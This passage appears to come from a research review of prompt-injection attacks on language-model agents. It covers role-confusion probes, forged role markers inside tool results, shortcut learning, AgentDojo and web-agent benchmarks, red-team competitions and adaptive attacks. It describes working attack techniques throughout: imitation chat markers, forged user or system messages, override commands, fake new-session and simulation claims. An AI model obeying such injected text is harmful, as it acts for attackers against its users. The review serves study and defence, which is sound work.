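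When given one instruction at a time, the eight models each followed it more than 94% of the time. When instructions conflicted, compliance with the system instruction ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the most compliant model. The researchers also measured how often each model followed the first instruction when both were in one user message. Compared with that baseline, using the system message raised compliance by 45 percentage points on Gemma-4-31B and 20 on gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 29 on Llama-3.1-8B. The drop on Llama may not be due to the system role, because using the system message also splits the instructions between two messages. Laddha and colleagues found that such a split greatly weakens the first instruction.

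The researchers then trained probes on three models to identify which of two conflicting instructions the model followed, the system's or the user's. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on conflicts where the model followed the system with the accuracy on those where it followed the user, so guessing gives 50%. Because models nearly always follow some instructions, whoever gives them, the researchers also trained a classifier for comparison. It was given only which conflict it was, how each instruction was worded, and which instruction came from the system and which from the user.

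| Model | Best probe | Classifier without activations | Where the best probe read the activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 80% | Last token of the prompt |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 75% | Last token of the reply |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93% | 77% | First token of the reply |

Only the Llama figure is a prediction made before the reply begins. Qwen's best result comes from the end of the reply, when the model has already followed one of the instructions, so it is much weaker evidence of an internal decision. Even on Llama, a high score is unsurprising, because the model's internal state must differ between cases where it follows one instruction and cases where it follows the other. The 17-point improvement over the classifier without activations is more informative than the 97%.

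The probes also seem to have learned something narrower than the instruction hierarchy. When the researchers trained a probe on one category of conflict and tested it on another, its average accuracy was 50% on Qwen and 56% on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 68% and 65% when the training and test categories were the same. A probe that had learned a general signal for "the system outranks the user" should have been much more accurate on new categories.

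An accurate probe may not show how to change the outcome either. The researchers added different directions to Llama's activations in four of the conflicts. Before this change, the model followed the system instruction in 13.2% of coherent replies. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to only 15.6%. Adding the average of four less accurate probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%, though two of the eight arrangements of instructions stayed near zero. Some of that gain may be a scoring error, since the scoring program counted at least one reply in the future tense as obeying an instruction to write in the present.

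### Whether role confusion causes obedience

Ye and colleagues call role confusion a cause of successful attacks, but they manipulated only the text and did not change role scores directly. In the agent test, changing the words around a command changed both its user score and the agent's behaviour. This does not show that the words affected behaviour by changing the score. A false message marker could also make the command stand out from the rest of the page, or suggest that the page has ended and a new task has begun. The regression accounts for the declared role but not for these other possible effects.

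A direct test would change the activations and leave the text alone. If moving an injected command's activations towards the user direction made the model obey the command more often, and moving them away made it obey less often, the role signal would be part of why the model obeys. The test would also need random directions as a control.

In *CounterSteer*, a Microsoft study, Russinovich (2026) confirmed that role scores predict attack success on gpt-oss-20b. He also intervened on activations in this way to test whether the role signal is a cause, and found that it affected whether one model followed injections but had no such effect on another. Whether injected text looked more like user text also depended on the dataset and the attack's wording.

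Russinovich found a different direction with a more consistent effect by taking the difference between a model's average activations when it followed an injected instruction and when it resisted one in closely matched cases. Adding this direction to the activations over injected text raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed injections from 13.5% to 55.8%, and it also raised the rate on three other models. The rate could not rise on a fifth, Gemma-4-31B, because it was already 100%. The activations over injected text therefore help determine whether a model obeys it. The role signal contributed slightly to the best direction for gpt-oss-20b and not at all to the one for Qwen3-30B.

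Role confusion also explains some attacks better than others. An attacker may leave the agent's intended action in place and change one detail, such as the recipient of an email the user asked it to send. In these attacks, Russinovich could not read the model's decision from the injected text, but only when the model wrote the altered detail into its tool call. A role score for the injected text may therefore be of little use for predicting what the agent will do.

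Ye and colleagues measured role scores in four open-weight models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, but tested the link between these scores and attacks on agents in only the smallest. They leave larger models to future work. Only the companies that run closed models can measure role scores in them, because a probe reads the model's activations and a public interface returns only text.

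## How training shapes the way models tell speakers apart

Role confusion is puzzling because a model could easily work out the true speaker. Each message opens with a special token followed by a word that names the role, so the model only has to look back to the latest such token and read the next word. If the software that assembles the input works as intended, someone writing a web page can't produce a special token, because text that spells one out reaches the model as several ordinary tokens.

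Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, propose an explanation for why models misidentify speakers. Ordinary training rarely forces a model to use the correct rule, because other rules give the same answers unless someone forges a message. On this account, role spoofing is a case of shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that works on its training data for the wrong reason.

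### Three rules that fit ordinary conversations

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes tokens in a series of layers, and each layer lets a token draw information from earlier ones. Edelman and colleagues proved that two layers are enough to identify the speaker. In their construction, the first layer records what comes immediately before each token. The second layer gives every earlier position *j* a score and reads the role from the position with the highest score. In slightly simplified form, the score is

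score(*j*) = κ*j* + β(*w*ⱼ + *g*ⱼ + η*f*ⱼ)

Here *w*ⱼ is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool", *g*ⱼ is 1 if a genuine marker comes just before it, and *f*ⱼ is 1 if an imitation marker does. Each is 0 otherwise. The κ term favours recent positions, β is large enough to outweigh it, and η sets how much an imitation counts.

Suppose κ is 1 and β is 200. A genuine marker and the word "tool", at position 20, introduce a web page. "Tool" scores 20 + 400 = 420. At position 60, the page contains an imitation marker followed by "user". If η is 0, "user" scores 60 + 200 = 260, and the network correctly treats the text as tool output. If η is 1, "user" scores 60 + 400 = 460, and the network attributes the text to the user.

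In training conversations without imitation markers, *f*ⱼ is always 0, so η has no effect on any output and training on them does not favor the safe setting. The same construction can also infer the speaker from content instead of markers, by checking whether the nearby words are more common in user messages or in tool results.

| Rule for identifying the speaker | Ordinary conversation | Imitated content | Imitated markers | Both imitated |
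| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge by content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Trust anything that looks like a marker | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Trust only genuine markers | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The entries for judging by content hold with high probability if the message is long and distinctive enough. The proof shows that a tiny network can represent the correct rule, but it doesn't show that training would find it.

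### Asking models who sent a message

Edelman and colleagues tested which cues real models use by giving them a conversation and asking whether a short snippet from it came from a tool result. They then compared the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" with the correct answer. This method measures whether a model recognises the speaker separately from whether it decides to obey.

One version tested content cues by merging several consecutive messages from a real agent conversation into one, so that part of the text read as if a different speaker had written it. The other tested structural cues by filling every message with random web text, so that the content gave no clue to the sender, and adding imitation markers.

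Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about misleading content but failed on imitation markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes on misleading content than on markers. That result is more notable because the researchers tried several imitations on each model and reported the most effective, which tilted the comparison towards mistakes on markers. But the results changed with the wording of the question, and Edelman and colleagues don't claim that any model uses a fixed mixture of cues.

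### Training against one kind of imitation

The researchers then trained a toy model, a two-layer network, to watch the choice of cues develop. In its made-up training conversations, the tokens in user messages and tool results came from different distributions. The network's own messages followed one distribution after a user message and another after a tool result, so its predictions for its next message showed which speaker it had identified.

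Training had three phases, loosely modelled on those of real language models:

- 500 steps of pretraining, in which 90% of the documents had no boundaries between messages and 10% had ordinary tokens as markers;
- 200 steps of instruction tuning on conversations with genuine special tokens;
- 400 steps of adversarial training, in which half of the documents contained a user message with tool-like content or the reverse, and the correct response followed the true role.

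After instruction tuning, the network did almost perfectly on ordinary conversations and resisted imitation markers, but imitated content fooled it. Adversarial training fixed that weakness but made the network vulnerable to imitation markers. An attack combining both kinds of imitation worked throughout. The network's attention had moved from nearby content to the latest role word, whether the marker before it was genuine or imitated.

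In a tenth of the toy model's pretraining documents, the ordinary tokens used in imitation markers had marked real boundaries, and nothing in the later phases trained the model to treat them differently. Something similar may happen in real models. Charles Ye, the first author of the role-probe study, suggests in forum comments posted as charlescye that models presumably see many chat transcripts in pretraining and inherit much of their behaviour towards roles from it. If so, later training has to override behaviour the model has already learned.

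Edelman and colleagues checked for the same problem in Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. Both kinds of imitation had completely fooled it in the attribution test. They trained one copy against imitated content and another against imitation markers, then tested both on imitations that were in neither copy's training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Original model | Trained against imitated content | Trained against imitation markers |
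| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitated content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to handle new examples of the kind of imitation it had trained on, but gained little protection against the other kind. The original Qwen failed both tests, so this experiment confirms the lack of transfer seen in the toy model, but not the trade of one weakness for another. The training and test questions were both about who sent a message, so the copies might behave differently when an injected message asks them to act.

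### Position and task type as shortcuts

Researchers had already found shortcuts in role learning. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy of Wallace and colleagues. The system message described a job and told the model to refuse certain requests. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore those limits, either in the user's message or at the end of the system message.

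The original model refused 100% of the time when the user lifted the limits and 74% of the time when the system message did. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the difference in how the model treated the two speakers, although it was meant to increase it. The model seems to have learned to reject sentences that lift the limits, regardless of who sends them.

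Wang and colleagues then removed attacks from the training data so that a model couldn't memorise them. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each one, the system message set a task, and the user message could be read either as material for that task or as a separate request. The model was supposed to treat it as material, so user text in these experiments had the same status as a tool result in an agent.

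The fine-tuned model resisted many attacks it hadn't seen, but when the researchers swapped the system and user text, its answers stayed largely the same. It had learned to follow the types of task that usually came from the system. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance to one set of attacks, which tried to extract the system message, from 33% to 96%.

This improved model used another shortcut, giving special status to whatever was closest to the start. In a test where it had to check a password, it resisted the user's attack every time without added text. Putting a few general sentences before the main instruction, such as a statement that the model is an AI assistant, reduced its success to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm after the main instruction. Adding blank tokens before the instruction also weakened the model's resistance, as did changing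 only the position numbers that mark each token's place. An operator who opens with background information and puts the rules further down could therefore lose protection.

Wang and colleagues left a gap in the position numbers to make the boundary easier to detect. If the last system token is number 40 and the gap is 512, the first user token becomes number 553 instead of 41. On the original training data, this raised Llama's resistance to extraction attacks from 33% to 62%, and its resistance to attempts to take over the task from 33% to 37%. Extra training of the role markers hardly helped.

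The swapped examples worked better on both attacks, with 96% and 72%, so a targeted fix can work better than a general one when the developer knows the shortcut. For the shortcut based on position, the gap worked better than extra training examples on every attack tested, and it doesn't require anyone to anticipate every arrangement of a system message.

Training a model against attacks can teach it shortcuts that interfere with normal use. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A version of Llama 3 trained with StruQ, a published defence, refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90%. Without that training, the model refused the second 4% of the time. Attacks usually come late in a prompt, and the defended model had apparently learned to reject late text. Words common in attacks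 also raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%.

More varied training data might make the correct rule easier to learn than a shortcut. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) studies a different task, in which "role" means a slot in an abstract pattern. It reports that models trained on a larger vocabulary still applied the rule when the usual associations between words and slots were reversed, while models trained on a small vocabulary with fixed associations did not.

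### Genuine markers and imitations

These failures don't mean that models ignore genuine markers. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much a genuine marker adds to an attack that uses the same characters. This matters because some common software for running open-weight models turns marker text inside a tool result into the real special token, which lets an attacker produce a boundary indistinguishable from a genuine one.

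Zhan and colleagues forged a system message inside a tool result and changed how the software encoded the markers, while keeping every character the same. They also controlled for the extra tokens that ordinary encoding produces. The table shows how often the agent called the attacker's harmful tool, over 400 cases per model. In the last column, plain words instead of markers name the speakers.

| Model | Genuine special tokens | Same text as ordinary tokens | Plain words |
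| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

On three of the four models, most of the attack's success comes from the special token itself. On Llama-3.1-8B and Seed-OSS-36B, imitation markers written in ordinary text did worse than plain words. On Qwen3-8B, the imitations worked nearly as well as the genuine tokens, but only when the model reasoned in writing before acting. When that reasoning was suppressed, the success rate fell to 35.8% with imitations and rose slightly with genuine tokens. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a genuine token signals a new turn directly, whereas the model has to infer one from ordinary text.

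They also compared three models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning always increased the advantage of genuine markers over imitations, so models do learn something about the secure signal from training. This partly conflicts with the toy model, which ended up treating both alike. But a model can give genuine markers more weight and still misidentify the speaker when an imitation is convincing enough. Edelman and colleagues also tested newer models, including closed ones, and combined fake markers with text written to sound like the speaker.

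### Imitated users in agent tasks

An agent may not complete an injected request for reasons unrelated to its source. It might refuse the same request from its user, or try and fail to carry it out. Edelman and colleagues therefore compared how often a model completed each task when the user asked for it and when the request came from a forged user message in a tool result.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed the attacker's task in 34.8% of cases when the user requested it and in 22.0% when injected text posing as the user did. The forged requests were therefore 63% as effective as real ones, so the 22.0% rate alone overstates how well the model resisted the attacks.

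| Model | User asked | Request injected | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |

The tasks came from the office-work part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for injections against agents. Each model faced more than 100 random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. Opus 5's ratio is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the model obeyed the forgery more often than the user. A model could also recognise the source of a forgery and comply anyway, so the ratio doesn't measure how often a model mistook forgeries for the user.

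These figures come from a permissive setting in which the attacker could put any text except genuine special tokens into a tool result. The harness also did not escape characters such as quotation marks and line breaks, although many real tools do. With AgentDojo's default formatting, which escapes these characters, the attack failed on Opus 5 but reached a ratio of 87% on GPT-5.4. In another common format that also escapes them, the ratios were 84% on Opus 5 and 83% on GPT-5.4. Formatting can therefore stop a particular forgery, but these results suggest that it is not a reliable defense.

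The researchers also built a simpler test with 24 tasks, such as forwarding an email or changing a thermostat. Any task could serve as either the user's or the attacker's, so the request revealed little about who had sent it. The forged user succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five of six models and 72.5% of the time on the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro. About a third of the possible attacks involved something sensitive, such as sending money to an outside account. The high success rates suggest that much of the resistance models show in other tests comes from caution about suspicious requests, as Ye and colleagues argued, and that models usually comply with a forged user when the request looks routine.

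### Detecting a forged speaker

The harness always has a record of which text came from a tool. If it could also detect which speaker the model attributes that text to, it could flag any mismatch. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent each passage. This exposed every forgery on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, but it takes a lot of extra computation. An attacker can also ask the model to lie about the source, which cut detection to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen.

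They then trained a linear probe to tell from a model's activations whether each token belonged to a tool result. The training conversations had genuine markers but random tokens for messages, so the probe could learn the effect of the markers but not the style of any speaker. In use, the probe scores every token in a tool result and raises an alarm if any token looks too little like tool output. Because a single token can trigger the alarm, an attacker can't hide a forgery in a long harmless page.

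The probe detected more than 99% of the successful forgeries on both models, with no false alarms on harmless text. It also detected the forgeries that came with a request to lie. It did better than probes trained directly on injections and the best of more than 100 role probes based on the method of Ye and colleagues. Ye and colleagues had trained their probes on single messages and left open whether they could be used as detectors.

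The probe raised no false alarms in about 2,150 harmless test runs. If the runs were independent, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.14%, or 14 in 10,000 runs. The researchers also left out forgeries that never fooled the model in eight attempts, which makes sense for a warning system but means the 99% doesn't apply to all attacks. The tests used fixed forgeries, so they don't show how well the probe would work against an attacker who keeps revising the text to avoid it.

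The probe can detect only role spoofing. If a model correctly classifies an instruction as web page text but follows it anyway, its classification matches the harness's label, so the probe detects nothing. The probe could also miss a false claim that a task is unfinished, since such a claim can work without appearing to come from the user.

### Style or a mixture of cues

Ye and colleagues argue that style overrides labels. Besides the role scores, they cite the finding that removing the typical style from forged reasoning cut its success rate from 61% to 10%. Edelman and colleagues argue that models differ in how much they rely on content and on structure. In a longer account of their work, Ye and colleagues describe the real label as one signal among many, so the two groups disagree only over whether style is the strongest cue in every model.

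The evidence so far favours a mixture. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about misleading content, which is hard to explain if style always prevails. The results of Zhan and colleagues also vary by model, even with identical text. But Ye and colleagues read activations in four open-weight models, while Edelman and colleagues mostly compared the answers of other models, so part of the difference between their findings may come from the method. One of Edelman's results supports Ye. A probe trained only on markers also detected forgeries made of content alone, so both cues seem to affect the activations in a similar way.

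Researchers could test the two views by independently varying style, genuine labels, imitation markers and position on the same models. After each stage of training, they would measure role scores, the models' answers about who is speaking, and the models' actions. If style is always dominant, it should have the largest effect in every model at every stage. If models learn a mixture of cues, the strongest cue should differ between models and change after training against imitated content, as it did in the toy model.

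Such an experiment would still not show whether a mistaken role causes the model to obey. Ye argues in his comments that it does, because changing the words around a fixed command works like randomly shifting the model's judgement of who is speaking, and the injection succeeds more often as the role score rises. This argument, borrowed from economics, holds only if the words affect obedience solely through role confusion. The study's own regression on declared roles leaves that in doubt.

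When researchers edit the activations instead, a failed edit is hard to interpret. Ye says that his team's early results from such edits looked good but proved unreliable, and that their probes probably read a trace of the role signal, not the signal that drives behaviour. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found that an edit's effect depends heavily on the layer. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they identified a direction that separates commands the user wants carried out from commands the user only wants summarised. Swapping the activations along this direction between two prompts never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but did so 82% to 98% of the time at layers 18 to 22. The two prompts asked for different tools and had the same speaker, so the direction may carry more than the role. In separate tests on attacks, edits that worked for one source of injected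 text, such as tool output, worked poorly for another, such as stored memory.

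## Benchmarks and red-team competitions with agents

Agent benchmarks test whether injected text changes what an agent does. The experimenter gives the agent a user's task, the tools to carry it out, and a tool result that contains the injection, then checks for a specific harmful outcome, such as a changed password or a payment to the attacker. Editing a model's activations can show what makes it follow one instruction over another, but not whether an agent with access to a mailbox would send the wrong email.

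Testing an agent is closer to real use than asking a model to choose between kilometres and miles, because the agent has work to finish and can do both the user's task and the attacker's. But it is also harder to tell why an attack on an agent failed.

### Usefulness and security in AgentDojo

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is the best-known benchmark for prompt injection against agents. It simulates applications for banking, travel booking, workplace chat and office work, and hides the attacker's request in a tool's output. In one banking example, a user asks how much they spent in March 2022. The agent fetches a list of transactions, and one transaction's subject line contains a request to change the user's password.

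AgentDojo scores security and usefulness separately. The security score is the attack success rate, which counts an attack only if the agent completes every step of the attacker's task. The usefulness score, called utility, is the share of user tasks the agent completes correctly, and researchers can measure it with or without an attack.

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026) shows why the security score and the score for completing users' tasks both matter. When the injected text was an ordinary request, gpt-oss-120b completed the attacker's task in only 0.3% of cases. But it also completed only 19.6% of users' tasks, down from 66.7% without an attack, because it made extra tool calls and its runs ended early. The security score alone would make the model look almost perfectly safe, even though an attacker who only wanted to disrupt its work would often have succeeded.

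An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it isn't capable enough to complete the attacker's task. Llama 4 Maverick completed the attacker's task in 1.0% of the same AgentDojo tests, but it completed only 22.8% of user tasks even without an attack. Edelman and colleagues accounted for this by comparing each injected request with the same request from the user.

### Persuading web agents to click

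In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) put injected text into copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They placed it where ordinary users can edit, such as in posts and the location field of a calendar event. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a button or link that led to the attacker's site, so the agent did not have to complete a long task for the attacker.

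Korgul and colleagues chose clicks as their measure of a successful attack because the attacker controls everything the agent reads after the click. Clicks are also easy to check, and no judge has to decide whether an agent refused or just failed halfway. However, a click does not mean that the attacker has stolen a password.

The benchmark combines 18 ordinary tasks with 35 injected texts, which makes 630 runs per model. Each text uses one of seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority or social proof, and one of five methods from research on attacking language models.

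| Model | User tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

Overall, 948 of 3,780 attacks (25%) succeeded. In another 639 runs, the agent read the injected text and then used up its limit of 35 steps. Some of these agents may have got stuck for other reasons, but the attack success rate would not include any that got stuck because of the injection.

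### Shares of successes and success rates

Korgul and colleagues break down the 948 successes by type of persuasion. Commands to override earlier instructions made up 11.6% of them, and role-play or storytelling made up 16.2%. These figures are shares of all successes, not success rates, which would divide each type's successes by the number of attempts of that type.

An attack type's share of all successful attacks can be very different from its success rate. Suppose an experimenter tries 900 override commands and 100 role-play attacks, and both work 20% of the time. Overrides would then make up 90% of the successes without being any more effective.

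The rates in this benchmark can be calculated because the design is balanced, with each of the five methods appearing in 126 of a model's 630 runs, or 756 runs across six models.

| Method | Successes | Share of successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed adversarial ending | 232 | 24.5% | 31% |
| Supplied reasoning steps | 226 | 23.8% | 30% |
| Many examples or turns | 226 | 23.8% | 30% |
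| Role-play or storytelling | 154 | 16.2% | 20% |
| Override commands | 110 | 11.6% | 15% |

Appeals to shared identity worked in 99 of 540 attempts (18%), a higher rate than override commands, but made up a smaller share of all successes (10.4%). Their share was smaller because there are seven persuasion principles and only five methods, so each principle had fewer attempts.

Override commands, the kind that hierarchy training targets, were about half as effective as the three strongest methods. Role-play did somewhat better than overrides, but every injected text also contained a persuasion principle and something to click, so its 20% doesn't measure the effect of an identity claim alone. The benchmark also has no texts without persuasion, so it doesn't show how much the persuasion added.

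The appearance of the page mattered more than the choice of persuasion principle. In a controlled comparison on one email task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and gpt-oss-120b each clicked a button in 46% of runs and a link with the same persuasive text in 6%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 66% and 9%. Success rates across the persuasion principles ranged only from 18% for shared identity to 32% for social proof.

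Small references to the user's task also helped the attacker. When Korgul and colleagues replaced general wording about accessing content with wording about the details of the meeting the user had asked about, the average success rate on a calendar task rose from 3.3% to 18.6%. On a food-delivery task, a similar change raised it from 6.7% to 16.7%, although DeepSeek-R1 became slightly less likely to click. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only two tasks, but the direction agrees with Fisher's finding that requests work better when they fit what the user wants.

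### What a persuasive conversation adds

An attacker who leaves text on a web page can't persuade the agent over several messages. Chang and colleagues tested a substitute, a forged conversation in which a user explains why the extra task is necessary and an assistant agrees to do it. They compared this with a single injected request, testing each version both in ordinary text and with forged message markers. The tests used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, an older benchmark that covers direct harm and data theft. The table shows average attack success rates for six open-weight models.

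| Injected text | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single request, ordinary text | 5.2% | 15.1% |
| Persuasive conversation, ordinary text | 20.0% | 7.7% |
| Single request, forged markers | 32.1% | 45.9% |
| Persuasive conversation, forged markers | 39.0% | 52.3% |

Forged markers had a large effect on both benchmarks. The conversation added about 7 points when combined with the markers. Without them, it raised the average on AgentDojo but lowered it on InjecAgent, mostly because it was much less effective on Llama 4 Maverick. The effect also varied by model. With forged markers, the conversation raised the AgentDojo rate from 55% to 81% on Qwen3-235B but lowered it from 29% to 14% on Kimi K2.

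It's also unclear whether persuasion explains the gains. The single request came with a command to ignore all previous instructions, while the conversation presented the attacker's task as an addition that the user had authorised. So besides adding persuasion, the conversation removed an obvious warning sign and left the user's own task in place. A fairer comparison would use a single request with the same claim of authorisation and without the command.

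### Public competitions

Benchmark designers can only include the attacks they think of. In a red-team competition, organisers pay outsiders to find others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that ran for a month in spring 2025 on a platform operated by Gray Swan AI. Participants attacked anonymous agents with simulated tools, either by chatting with them directly or by planting text in data the agents would read.

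*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition that allowed only indirect injections and defined success more strictly. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it.

| | Spring 2025 competition | Later competition |
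| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

The rules, scenarios and models all differed, so agents may have improved despite the similar rates in the last row. The rates also depend on what is counted. Zou and colleagues mainly report successes per user session, and on that measure indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%.

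Attackers eventually got every model in the spring 2025 competition to carry out every kind of harmful behaviour tested. Forged system messages that added an exception to a rule or replaced the rules entirely were among the most common attacks. Attackers also commonly claimed that a new session had begun, so that the earlier restrictions seemed to belong to a conversation that was over. The competition shows that claims casting doubt on earlier instructions can be part of a successful attack, but not how much they contribute.

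Dziemian and colleagues did calculate success rates by type of attack:

- 3.3% for text that gives the agent a new persona;
- 3.4% for text that impersonates the user or an authority;
- 3.4% for explicit commands to override the rules;
- 3.7% for fake errors with a recovery procedure.

All four rates are close to the overall rate of 3.2%, but the type of attack may still matter. Language models assigned the labels, about four per attempt on average, so one success could count towards several types. Participants also chose which agents to attack and how. The balanced design of Korgul and colleagues is better suited to comparing types of attack, although its attacks are weaker.

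Attacks often transferred from one model to another, and those that worked on the most resistant models transferred best. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the later competition, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks selected for beating Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, built on the claim that the agent was inside a simulation with special controls, worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios.

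Larger or more capable models weren't reliably safer. Zou and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o but was not correspondingly harder to attack. In the later competition, the correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The more capable Claude models did resist attacks better than the less capable ones. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods probably matter more than general capability.

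These rates don't measure the risk to an ordinary user, because participants had information that a stranger editing a web page usually lacks. They could read the conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause.

### Repeated attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker's chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 100 attempts, that chance is about 63% at a 1% success rate and 39% at Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, at least one success is almost certain.

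The competition data show why real attempts aren't independent. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had come from, at least half worked again. The 0.5% success rate for Opus 4.5 is an average across different texts, most of which probably have almost no chance of working, while a few work about half the time. An attacker therefore gains little by sending a bad text 100 times, but may need only two or three attempts with a good one.

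Zou and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attacks, using ones that had already worked in their competition. A single attack per scenario caused a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. After ten attacks per scenario, most models had committed a violation in nearly all scenarios.

### Attackers who adapt

Benchmarks with a fixed set of attacks allow fair comparisons because every model is tested on the same text. But developers can train against those attacks or similar ones, and real attackers can write new ones. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that a model resists known attacks.

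In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They used automated attackers that revised their text in response to the defended model's behaviour, and also ran a competition with over 500 human participants. The original evaluations of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero. Against the adaptive attackers, the rates were above 90% for most of the defences.

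The AgentDojo benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that alter the prompt. An automated search for better attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the search. These increases reflect both better attacks and more chances to find one that works, so the higher rates are not the probability that a single message succeeds.

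In one method, the attacking model learned by trial and error. Against defences that relied on training, most of its attempts ended up impersonating system-level prompts, even though the search was not based on any theory of role confusion.

On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search found a successful attack in 69% of cases, while the human participants together found one in every case. Their success came from many people working on the same problems, so it shows more about what a determined crowd can do than about what one attacker can do.

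### Results for 2026 models

Fixed attacks now have little effect on the best models, and override commands may be close to useless against some of them. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested injections in documents rather than agents, reports that override commands never worked on Claude Sonnet 5. The average success rate across all attack types was 10.7% against Sonnet 5 and 84% to 90% against three older open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

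Replayed human attacks are also becoming less effective. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) cite a success rate below 1% for attacks from the Gray Swan competition when replayed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The figure comes from Google's safety report on Gemini 4, and Kurakin and colleagues also work for Google DeepMind.

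Their own experiments were less reassuring. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to get the agent to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. Because the action is harmless, the test comes closer than most to measuring role perception as Ye and colleagues described it. A group of cooperating Gemini 4 Argon agents had up to 320 tries per scenario.

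| Model under attack | Scenarios lost within 150 tries | Scenarios lost within 320 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

The attacker's ability made a large difference. When the attacking agents ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for 150 tries. A perfect score against one attacker may therefore not hold once a stronger one is available.

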